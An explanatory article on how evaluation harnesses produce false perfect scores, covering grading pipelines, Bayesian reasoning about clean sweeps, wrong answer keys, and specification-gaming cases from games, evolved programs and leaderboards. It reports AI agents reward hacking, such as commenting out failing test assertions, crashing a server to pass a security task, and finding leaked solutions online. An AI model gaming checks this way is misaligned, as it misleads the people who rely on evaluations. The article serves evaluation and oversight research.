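# Implausibly perfect scores as evidence that an evaluation harness is broken

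## How a benchmark score is made, and when a perfect one is improbable

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be school arithmetic problems, multiple-choice physics questions, bugs to fix in real software or errands in a web browser. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, researchers and governments treat them as measures of what the model can do.

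A benchmark's harness is the program that sets up each task, runs the system being tested, calls the grader and reports the total. The grader, which is part of the harness, decides whether an output earns credit. Depending on the benchmark, it is a set of tests, a comparison of text strings, a formula or a second AI model acting as judge. Like all software, harnesses have bugs, and some of those bugs raise scores. Programs and people have repeatedly reached perfect scores, and a few physically impossible ones, without doing the tasks. A score of 100% can therefore indicate an excellent system or a faulty test, and an evaluator can often estimate which is more likely before reading any logs.

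Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that take many steps using tools such as a shell, a browser or a code editor. A trace records, in order, an agent's actions and the information it received in one attempt.

### One coding task, from setup to total

A task in the style of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports on public Python projects, gives an agent a bug report and a copy of the project's code. The agent has to change the code to fix the bug. Producing a published score from this task involves the environment, the agent's output, the grader, the averaging and the report, and errors can enter at any of these stages.

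To create the environment, the harness starts a container, a sealed-off miniature computer with its own files, and loads the project as it stood before anyone fixed the bug. Anything else in the container can affect the result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. An open network connection can also give an agent an unfair advantage, because it may find the real project's fix online. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites a report of agents that retrieved code from GitHub, the site that hosts most such projects, through servers meant for installing packages. Sometimes the environment does not start. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench,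 when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

The agent's output is a patch, a file that lists the changed lines. Its quality depends on both the model and the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. In Epoch AI's comparison, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The company that serves the model can also affect the score. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, and others refused requests because of rate limits. If a harness scores those failures as wrong answers, it is partly measuring the provider.

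After the agent finishes, a grader tests its patch. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of changes to AI infrastructure code, gives each agent two and a half hours, then applies its patch to a clean copy of the old code in a separate container. It also replaces the whole test directory with the version from after the real fix, so an agent gains nothing by editing the tests. SWE-bench uses two lists of tests. The first contains tests that failed before the real fix and must now pass, and the second contains tests that passed before it and must still pass. A patch that does nothing should fail on the first list, and one that breaks another feature should fail on the second.

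Graders still make mistakes, and some download packages during grading, so their verdict can change when someone updates a package. Cutting off the network prevents this, but a correct patch that needs a different package version may then fail to build and be marked wrong. The benchmark's own correct answer, the reference solution, should earn full credit, and other scores can depend on whether it does. *InfraDev* counts a task as solved when a patch passes at least as many test cases as the reference solution. If a broken environment left the reference solution passing none, every submission would meet that rule, including an empty file.

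An average score depends on which tasks are counted in the denominator. Suppose a system submits 300 patches for 500 tasks and all 300 pass. Its score is 60% if the missing patches count as failures and 100% if they are dropped. For this reason, *InfraDev* gives a missing, empty or unusable patch zero. It counts harness crashes separately so that they are not mistaken for model failures. The score also depends on how repeated attempts are combined. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt has a 42% chance of succeeding in all three of three attempts. The same agent has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three. Each percentage is correct, but a middling agent can look almost perfect if its score is reported without a label showing which one it is.

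Whoever writes the report chooses which runs to include, copies the totals and states an uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Readers of such reports will mistake noise for a real difference too often.

Mistakes in this process can lower a score as well as raise it. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that bugs can make a pass rate understate what an agent can do, and Stanford University (2025) describes benchmark flaws that promote weak models and penalise better ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The same model scored 95% after an Anthropic researcher found this and other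 faults and the team moved to a less restrictive scaffold.

### Four sources of a false perfect score

A false 100% can arise because the system exploited the grader, the run ended before anything was checked, the report was wrong, or the answers had leaked. Each cause needs a different repair.

Reward hacking is raising the measured score without doing the task the score is meant to measure, and the term most often refers to exploiting the grader. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the logs of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre. On SWE-bench Verified, they found agents that commented out assertions that would have made a test fail. On an internal security benchmark, agents were supposed to exploit a specific vulnerability but instead crashed the target server with a flood of requests, and the grader accepted this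 as a success. This happened in at least 4.8% of the logs on that benchmark, compared with 0.2% for the disabled assertions on SWE-bench Verified.

A harness can record a false pass without anyone cheating if the run ends before the work is checked. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and by convention zero means that nothing went wrong. A test program that stops cleanly before its first test also returns zero, so a harness that checks only the exit code will record a pass. A grader can also give credit for a missing answer. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an empty submission that received full credit on the agent benchmark WildClawBench. Evaluators look for such faults by running a null agent, a program that does nothing or gives the same empty answer every time, and checking whether it receives credit.

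In the third case, the system may have solved the problems legitimately, but the published score does not reflect its performance. In September 2024 Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama model, with scores of 99.2% on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 79.7% on the harder benchmark MATH. Outside testers could not reproduce the results, and some alleged fraud. About a month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, said he had found a bug in how the evaluation code handled responses from an external service. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives his corrected scores as 95.22% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH. Some of the testers remained unconvinced, but the correction shows that one piece of evaluation code can change a published score by almost nine points,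 as it did on MATH.

The fourth source is contamination, in which the system gets leaked answers from its training data or by searching during the test. Hamin and Edelman found that some agents searched the web for published walkthroughs of the hacking puzzles in Cybench. To check for leaks through training data, researchers can write new questions in the same style and see whether scores hold. Scale Labs reports that the accuracy of some models fell by up to 13% on GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K, while leading models such as GPT and Claude lost little.

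Hamin and Edelman instead use two categories, solution contamination and grader gaming, both of which require the model to do something. Shao and colleagues classify cases by where the shortcut enters: a public answer, hidden files, a predictable task generator, feedback during the attempt, or the scoring code itself. They stress that a false score can occur without any strategy on the agent's part. They also measure how much the shortcut inflates the score by subtracting the score on the same task without it from the score obtained through it. For the empty WildClawBench submission, the difference was 1.00, the full range of the scale.

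### The odds of a clean sweep

If a system solves each of n tasks with probability p, and success on one task doesn't change the probability of success on another, the probability of a perfect score is pⁿ. On 500 tasks, a system with p = 0.99 gets a perfect score with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066, or about once in 150 runs. At p = 0.999, the probability is 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. Raising p by less than one percentage point therefore makes a perfect score likely rather than rare, though it would barely change the average score.

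Whether the harness is broken is then a question for Bayes' rule. Suppose that before seeing any score an evaluator gives a 5% probability to a broken harness, counting all four sources above as breakage, and thinks that a broken harness reports exactly 100% in 30% of cases. For the system with p = 0.99:

P(broken, given 100%) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.0066) = 0.0150 / 0.0213 ≈ 71%

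For p = 0.999 only the last factor changes:

P(broken, given 100%) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.61) = 0.0150 / 0.5945 ≈ 2.5%

In the second case the perfect score has lowered the suspicion from 5% to 2.5%, because a sound harness was likelier to produce it than a broken one. The two explanations predict 100% equally well when pⁿ is 0.30, which on 500 tasks means p ≈ 0.9976. Below that ability a perfect score counts against the harness, and above it in the harness's favour. The number of tasks matters as much as the ability:

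| Chance of solving each task | Independent tasks | Chance of a perfect score | Probability that the harness is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.61 | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 198 | 0.14 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 500 | 0.0066 | 71% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 0.61 | 2.5% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 0.077 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 198 | 0.00004 | 99.8% |

(GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions, has 198.)

The 5% prior and the 30% chance that a broken harness reports exactly 100% are illustrative. Lowering only the prior, to 1%, reduces the 71% to 32%, and lowering only the 30%, to 5%, reduces it to 29%. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs and found that most agreed closely, which suggests a low prior for a plain multiple-choice test that many people have run. Agent benchmarks have more parts that can fail. When Shao and colleagues audited traces from agent benchmarks,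 the share with a shortcut that had affected the score ranged from zero on several benchmarks to 67% on one. As for the 30%, it is plausible that broken harnesses tend to report exactly 0% or 100%, since one defective line of code grades every task in the same way.

The weakest input is p, because nobody knows a new system's true success rate, and a perfect score is often the first strong evidence about it. An evaluator who considers 0.99 and 0.999 equally likely should expect a perfect score from a sound harness with probability 0.31. The posterior is then 4.9%, almost the same as the prior. The argument therefore requires some independent reason to think that the system is not that good, such as its results on similar tasks or the scores of closely related systems. Such a reason is harder to find when capabilities jump between one model and the next.

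*Too good to be true*, a 2016 paper by Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, analyses the general effect using a police line-up in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It then adds a small chance that the line-up is biased, in which case 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If one line-up in a hundred is biased and the prior probability of guilt is one half, no number of unanimous witnesses brings the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one in ten thousand is biased, ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Past a certain point, further agreement mainly supports the hypothesis that the line-up is biased. In the benchmark example with p = 0.99, a broken harness becomes the more likely explanation at 413 correct answers in a row.

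A reply on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, suggests that the line-up result may depend heavily on an assumption of independence. That concern is justified for benchmarks because tasks come in groups, such as twenty bugs from one code project or six questions about one passage of text. A system that can interpret the project's code correctly may well fix all twenty bugs, so a perfect score is less improbable than the number of tasks implies. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that a group whose scores are perfectly correlated counts as a single observation. If 500 tasks formed 50 such groups, the chance of a perfect score at p = 0.99 would be 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61, and the posterior would fall from 71% to 2.5%.

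Real groups lie somewhere between. Leslie Kish's formula from survey statistics, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), estimates the equivalent number of independent tasks by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average group size and ρ the correlation within a group. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 500 tasks are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. The formula concerns the error of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of a perfect score. A more direct method gives each group its own success rate, scattered around the overall one, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) does for grouped questions. If those rates are drawn from a beta distribution with the same correlation, the chance of a perfect score is 0.23 and the posterior is 6%. Moderate correlation is thus enough to reduce a strong suspicion to a faint one,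 so relying on the 71% figure requires first showing that the tasks are close to independent.

### The score ceiling

The argument so far has assumed that the benchmark's own answers are correct. Often some are wrong, which makes the argument against a perfect score much stronger. The score ceiling is the highest score an honest solver could reach, given wrong answer keys, faulty tests or physical limits. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a flawless solver is marked wrong on those tasks and scores 97%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, it loses 15 marks. To score 100%, a system must reproduce all 15 errors. Even if it had an independent one-in-ten chance of making each error, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small for any plausible ability or prior to make an honest perfect score credible.

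The standard survey of wrong answer keys is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021). They used an algorithm to flag labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio where the label disagreed with a trained model's confident prediction. They showed the flagged items, or a sample of them for the two largest sets with many flags, to five paid workers each. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it, and about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. ImageNet, for years the main benchmark in computer vision, had 5.83%. The average was 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged.

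These error rates give only an approximate ceiling on scores. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, the workers agreed on a different label for 1,428. For another 597, they thought both the given label and the alternative applied, so a perfect classifier will sometimes match the given label by luck. Matching wrong labels also does not prove a leak, because when mistakes follow a pattern, a model can learn it from training data that contains the same pattern. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, but did worse on the same images once the labels were corrected.

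Later audits covered language model benchmarks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks by reading every question on which at least one of several leading models had disagreed with the key. In 300 GSM8K problems they removed 26 as badly posed and corrected the answer to one, though their introduction puts the benchmark's error rate at 5%. They found problems in up to 30% of reading comprehension examples. On GSM8K and three other benchmarks, the share of flawed questions was larger than the models' reported error rate, so the models must have been marked correct on some questions that had no sound answer. This can happen because a model reads an ambiguous question the way the question's author did, or because it has seen the key.

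Vendrow and colleagues also rebuilt the fifteen sets so that 100% is attainable, and on most of them no model they tested in January 2025 reached it. A perfect score on a cleaned set is easier to take at face value. On an old set, outsiders can use the ceiling to spot a suspicious score. Before Chaudhary found his bug, users had noticed that Reflection 70B's GSM8K score was too high, as DailyAI's *Is Reflection 70B the most powerful open-source LLM or a scam?* reported. They reasoned that because some of the keys are wrong, scoring above 99% required giving the same wrong answers. That was good reason to check the score, although the argument is weaker than it sounded, because Vendrow and colleagues found only one plainly wrong key among the 300, and the other 26 defective questions left room for a lucky match.

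The most recent audit estimates a ceiling for each question. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks and fitted a model borrowed from educational testing. It gives the probability that a system of ability θ matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and c is the chance of matching by a guess. The remaining term, d, is the probability that an arbitrarily strong system matches the key. For a sound question it is close to 1. Where stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones, the data fit d = 0 better than d = 1, and the key is probably wrong. Among the 200 questions that this test flagged most strongly, 95%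 had wrong keys, by the consensus of several strong models. Many errors were old ones. Mistakes in GSM8K had passed unchanged into later benchmarks that reused its problems.

Land and Bikel used the list of wrong keys to check which systems agreed with them. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B did so far more than the rest, matching the wrong keys 78% of the time, against 38% for comparable models. It is a reward model, meaning a model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them; Land and Bikel say they cannot tell which from the answers alone. In coding benchmarks, the equivalent of a wrong key is a test that rejects a correct fix, and SWE-bench Verified has enough of those to lower the highest score a system can be expected to reach.

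### Zeros, ties and weak systems that match strong ones

A score is degenerate if the way it was computed made it perfect, zero, constant or physically impossible. The reasoning about perfect scores also applies to the other kinds. The evaluator compares how probable the score is if the harness measures ability with how probable it is if something else determined the score.

A score of 0% can be as improbable as one of 100%. An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts will fail 100 times in a row with probability 0.006, nearly the same as the probability of the perfect score at p = 0.99. According to Anthropic's guide, a 0% pass rate over many attempts by a leading model is most often a sign of a broken task. But if the task is so hard that the true success rate is one in ten thousand, a sound harness should also show a hundred failures. Attempts can also fail together because they share a cause,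 such as a container with too little memory, and then a hundred failures provide little more evidence than one.

Identical scores are suspicious because even equally able systems rarely score exactly the same. If two systems each solve 80% of 500 independent tasks on average, they will tie about 3% of the time, and three such systems will tie roughly once in 900. Ties are more common in practice because similar models fail on the same tasks, but when a setting that should change the score doesn't, the result still needs explaining. Epoch AI found such a case with gpt-oss, an open model with three levels of reasoning effort. All three levels performed the same through one provider because the effort setting never reached the model.

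When a weak system scores as well as a strong one, the most likely technical reason is that the score depends on something both can do. Shao and colleagues audited runs by GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 on Frontier Science, a set of research problems drawn from published papers. They found that 65.0% of GPT-5.5's passing runs and 69.7% of Kimi-k2.6's had earned credit through a shortcut, mostly by finding the source paper and transcribing it. The difference is within the margin of error. Any system that can search the web can do this, regardless of its scientific ability. The null agent is the extreme case, since it has no ability by construction and the score it should get is known beforehand: zero on a coding task, and about 25% on four-option questions if it always answers "A".

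A tie near the top can also mean that the benchmark is saturated, with the best systems scoring so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Total scores alone do not distinguish a saturated benchmark from a leaking one. Evaluators could tell the two apart by testing the systems on harder questions of the same type, or by reading the traces of the weaker system's passing runs.

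## Games, simulators and evolved programs, to 2018

Many of the early documented false scores come from programs that improve by trial and error. A researcher writes a scoring formula, and a computer tries thousands of candidate programs or strategies and keeps the ones that score best. If exploiting a fault in the scoring code gives a higher score than doing the task, the search tends to settle on candidates that exploit the fault.

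### Reward, episodes and termination

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions. The program is also called an agent, though before 2018 it usually controlled a joystick or a simulated motor, not a shell or a browser. At each step it takes an action, and the environment, meaning the game or simulator, returns an observation, a number called the reward, and a flag that marks whether the episode has ended. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position to an ending. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, describe OpenAI's toolkit for this research and give the aim as a high expected total reward per episode, reached in as few episodes as possible. The score of one episode is

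G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the step at which the episode ends. The agent's actions affect T as well as the rewards, so it can raise G just by changing how long the episode lasts.

When most steps lose points, an agent can score higher by ending the episode early. In Taxi, one of Gym's practice problems, the agent gains 20 points for delivering a passenger and loses 1 point per step, so a delivery that takes 30 steps scores −10. If the taxi could also end the episode by driving off the map, doing so on the first move would score −1, and an agent that had found only slow routes would learn to do that instead.

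An agent that earns a point for every step can raise its score by prolonging the episode. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright and gets 1 point per step until the pole leans too far or the cart leaves the track. A perfect agent would continue forever, so Gym's original version stops at 200 steps. Long episodes are the goal in CartPole, but in most games an agent rewarded this way can earn the same points by stalling instead of playing.

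An agent that can collect the same reward repeatedly can score more by looping than by finishing the course. If finishing earns a total of B points and each k-step loop earns r points, then looping for T steps earns about rT/k points, which exceeds B once T exceeds kB/r. With a course worth 1,000 points and a 50-step loop worth 30, looping earns more in any episode longer than about 1,670 steps.

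Time limits stop endless episodes but can distort what the agent learns. Many algorithms estimate the value of a position as the reward just received plus the value of the next position, and they set the value after an ending to zero. If the clock stops CartPole at step 200 with the pole upright, the algorithm records almost no value for that position, though the same position at step 20 is worth another 180 points. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish limits that are part of the task from limits that researchers use only to give the agent varied experience. In the first case, the agent's input should include the time remaining. In the second, the algorithm should not treat reaching the limit as a failure. They report that mishandling either case produces worse strategies and unstable training. Gym used the same flag for both kinds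 of ending.

### Programs that evolved around their tests

Digital evolution copies programs with random changes, ranks the copies with a scoring formula called a fitness function, and breeds from the best. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers in the field for first-hand stories of unexpected results and published 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They selected for surprise, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such results occur, but it does explain how each false score arose.

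Two of the clearest cases involve GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for buggy programs. In one set of experiments, the fitness function compared a program's output with the ideal output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs with perfect scores appeared at once, but the researchers inspected them and found that they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted all the target files. The fitness function gave a perfect score when those files were missing, so every other program in the population then got one too.

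The scores were a good clue in this case, because one lucky mutation can make one program perfect but cannot fix the others. Many perfect scores at once therefore point to something the programs share. The remedy now would be to isolate each program by keeping its files and permissions separate from the grader's.

MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order but not whether it contained the same numbers as the input. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. The perfect score would have raised no suspicion, since a properly repaired sorter would also have passed every test. Running a null agent beforehand would have revealed the flaw in the tests. In another project, the fitness function limited processor time, and GenProg produced programs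 that slept for ever, because a sleeping program uses none. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers eventually got working repairs in all these cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

A program can also win by crashing its opponent. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One student entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by requesting a move extremely far away. The other programs expanded the board they held in memory to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The results alone would have looked like those of a strong player. In 2025 language models got credit in a similar way, by ending test runs before the checks had finished.

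Robert Feldt's work of the same year is the best early example of a researcher distrusting a score because it was too good. He was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and because the problem was hard, he expected to wait many generations for good solutions. Nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. Some of the evolved controllers produced a braking force too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. The fitness function rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot, so zero force earned a perfect score. In reality, a force that large would have been disastrous. Feldt had an independent reason to think the solutions could not be that good yet, which the Bayesian argument for a broken harness requires.

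In other cases the researchers had to watch the behaviour to understand the scores. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and typical ones stood about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm. Some got high scores by being tall, so he changed the formula to measure how far the creature's lowest block rose. Some very tall creatures then scored nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw that they were toppling head first and swinging the foot of a long pole into the air instead of jumping.

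William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got excellent results, but all the atoms occupied the same point. The physicists saw that this was impossible and patched their model. The next search produced results that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They noticed something odd about the networks rather than the scores: some of the best performers had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The experiment had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last been right. Randomising the order removed this shortcut.

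Some suspiciously good scores were legitimate. Babak Hodjat's system evolved solutions to a signal-routing problem, but they seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters assumed the fitness calculation had a bug and tested the solutions on every possible input, but every answer was correct. The solutions relied partly on the order in which the software evaluated the rules. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms that followed a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended. The researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too far and lose a little fitness. In one run, an organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution, and it did follow the experiment's rules. A fixed step count would presumably fail on a trail of another length, so the perfect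 score is weaker evidence of a general ability to follow trails.

### Players that paused, circled and broke the game

Tom Murphy's program for playing Nintendo games had no built-in definition of winning. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) explains that the program used a short recording of his own play to find places in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory where the numbers tended to go up. It then tried sequences of button presses in an emulator, a software copy of the console, and chose those that made the numbers rise further. Murphy published the paper on 1 April in the proceedings of a joke conference, with a note that the work was real.

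The method did well on Super Mario Bros. and very badly on Tetris. The program stacked pieces worse than a random player would, probably because the game gives a few points for placing each piece, and it completed no lines. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed. It could pause because Murphy had pressed the same button to get through the menus in his recording. He saw similar behaviour in Bubble Bobble, where the program paused for about a thousand frames until its random search found a safe continuation. He attributes this to some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, that keep rising during a pause and make a paused game look like modest progress. Murphy found the trick by watching the game. The lack of completed lines also made the failure at Tetris obvious, but the program's own measure of progress did not reveal it.

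The best-known case of an agent looping for points is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The post describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that points would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, hitting three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

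An agent could not earn that many points by completing the course in the normal way. Someone who saw only the benchmark total and did not know that limit would have thought the agent was somewhat better than people. The score correctly recorded the points earned, but the error was using points to measure racing. DeepMind (2020) later explained the case as one of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that the reward for moving from position s to position s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a fixed measure of progress such as distance along the course. If later rewards are not discounted, potential-based rewards add up to zero around any closed loop, because the boat returns to the same Φ, so circling in the lagoon would have earned nothing.

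OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) reports that, while preparing a collection of over 1,000 games, the company found numerous other examples of agents farming for points, as the boat had. Characters in Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance got stuck in endless loops. In *Retro Contest*, about a contest on the game Sonic the Hedgehog, Hesse, Schulman and colleagues showed an agent that had learned to slip through the walls of a level, which let it get further to the right and raised its score.

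The most extreme score came from Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested whether a very simple evolutionary method from the 1970s could compete with newer ones. In each round, the method created 798 variants of a neural network by adding random noise to its roughly 1.7 million weights, played one game with each variant, and took a weighted average of the best 50. They trained three networks per game and tested each over 30 episodes. The Q\*bert networks averaged about 5,100, 16,700 and 263,000 points.

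The 263,000 was an average of two very different outcomes. In eight of the 30 episodes, the agent completed the first level and then jumped about apparently at random. The game failed to move on to the second level, the platforms started to blink, and the agent gained points rapidly until the episode reached its limit of 25,000 steps, by which time it had almost a million. That score was mostly a result of the time limit, and a longer episode would probably have given a higher one. The trick failed in the other 22 episodes. The reported standard deviation, 433,050, is larger than the mean. Eight scores of about 970,000 and 22 of a few thousand would produce almost exactly those two figures.

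Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe the bug in their account of inspecting the agents' play. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, retell the story and put the previous best score at around 24,000, so the new score alone was reason enough to look. They add that the game's counter goes up only to 99,999 and had rolled over many times, and that the original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug. The two papers give different accounts of a second trick, in which the agent jumps off the pyramid to lure an enemy after it. In *Back to Basics*, the agent loses a life but earns enough points to gain another, whereas Lehman and colleagues write that the game does not count the jump as a lost life.

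A perfect score was not suspicious in itself. In the same experiments, the rival algorithm won at Pong by 21 points, the largest possible margin, in every test episode with all three of its networks. Pong is easy for such methods, so nobody had reason to question the result.

Researchers at the time mostly treated these cases as amusing faults of particular simulators. Lehman and colleagues write that researchers usually fixed the bug, restarted the experiment and told the story at a conference for comic relief. Kotaku, a video game news site, covered a list of such cases kept by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna after game developers had shared it on Twitter. OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game but argued that it pointed to a general difficulty, because people often train systems on whatever is easy to measure. Each case had a local cause and usually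 a local repair, but the physicists' second impossible result and Krcah's second set of towering jumpers both came after a repair, which favours OpenAI's reading.

### The OpenAI Gym scoreboard

Gym also had a public website where people could compare results. When OpenAI launched the toolkit, it said it had decided against traditional leaderboards, because people can hand-craft a solution to one task or overfit a method to it, and what matters for research is how general the method is. The site still had a scoreboard for every environment. Brockman and colleagues wanted it to work as a kind of peer review, in which users linked to their code and explained how to reproduce the result.

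Users trained their agents on their own computers, where Gym's monitoring software logged every step and restart, and then uploaded the results. The upload command for the programming language R, described in R Documentation's *upload*, takes a directory of training results, a user key and a label for the algorithm. There was no hidden test set. Brockman and colleagues note that running users' code on unseen environments would have been expensive, so other users had to judge from the write-up and the code whether a method had merely been tuned to the task.

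Besides final performance, the scoreboards tracked how fast an agent learned. Some environments, such as Pendulum and Acrobot, had no score at which they counted as solved. For those that had such a threshold, the figure called "episodes before solve" counted the episodes an agent played before its average score over 100 consecutive episodes reached it. A low number was meant to indicate an efficient learner. The OpenAI Gym wiki's *Leaderboard*, a page that anyone can edit and that replaced the website's scoreboards, shows how widely the entries varied:

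| Environment | Average score that counts as solved | Fewest episodes listed | Most episodes listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −110 | 0 | 1,967 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 0 | 200 |
| LunarLander | 200 | 16 | 499,474 |
| BipedalWalker | 300 | 0 | 47,956 |

The zeros have an innocent explanation. Zhiqing Xiao, the user who submitted them, notes beside each one that the agent used a preset formula, meaning that a person had worked out in advance which action to take in each position. The program met the threshold in its first 100 episodes, so the number of episodes before that was zero. The entries are accurate but meaningless as a measure of learning, because the program learned nothing and the column doesn't count the work its author did beforehand.

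Small positive numbers can be almost as uninformative. A tutorial on CartPole, *simple algoritms for solving cartpole*, multiplies the four numbers that describe the cart and pole by four weights and pushes left or right depending on the sign of the total. It picks the weights at random and stops as soon as one set keeps the pole up for 200 steps, so a lucky first guess would finish after one episode. That stopping rule is also easier to meet than Gym's, which required an average of 195 over 100 episodes.

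Some entries did contain errors. CarRacing counts as solved at 900 points, and one user reported 901. According to a footnote on the wiki, the user's code gave back some of the points lost when the agent died, to make training easier, and kept doing so during the final evaluation. Others ran the same agent without the extra points and got 820. The 901 looked ordinary beside neighbouring entries of 903 to 913, and only rerunning the agent exposed the mistake.

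According to the wiki, OpenAI withdrew the scoreboards because a simpler wiki might do the job more efficiently. The wiki does not mention false or meaningless scores. Maintenance of Gym as a whole was also declining, and according to the Farama Foundation, which took over the project in early 2021, nobody was maintaining it by late 2020.

A later leaderboard, run for students on the AI platform Hugging Face, had impossible scores. In *The score is fake*, xszhou pointed out that many people had 1,000 points on a version of CartPole where the maximum is 500, and traced this to evaluation code that ran under the submitter's control. An organiser replied that they had chosen not to check scores because the leaderboard was educational and there was nothing to win. xszhou answered that the false scores had still done some harm, because he had kept trying to match them and could not work out what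 he was doing wrong.

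## Public competitions and language-model judges, 2011 to 2024

Prediction contests keep the answers and the grader on the organiser's server, so contestants cannot change the scoring code as they could on the CartPole leaderboard. Some contestants have still obtained false scores by working out the answers from the scores the server returned, and others by finding the answers elsewhere.

### What each public score reveals

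In a contest on Kaggle, the most widely used platform for such competitions, the organiser publishes a training set with correct labels and a test set without labels. Contestants submit predictions for the whole test set. The server immediately scores each submission on part of the test set, typically 30%, and ranks the teams on a public leaderboard. Scores on the rest determine the private leaderboard, which appears after the deadline and decides who wins. The organiser does not reveal which examples belong to which part.

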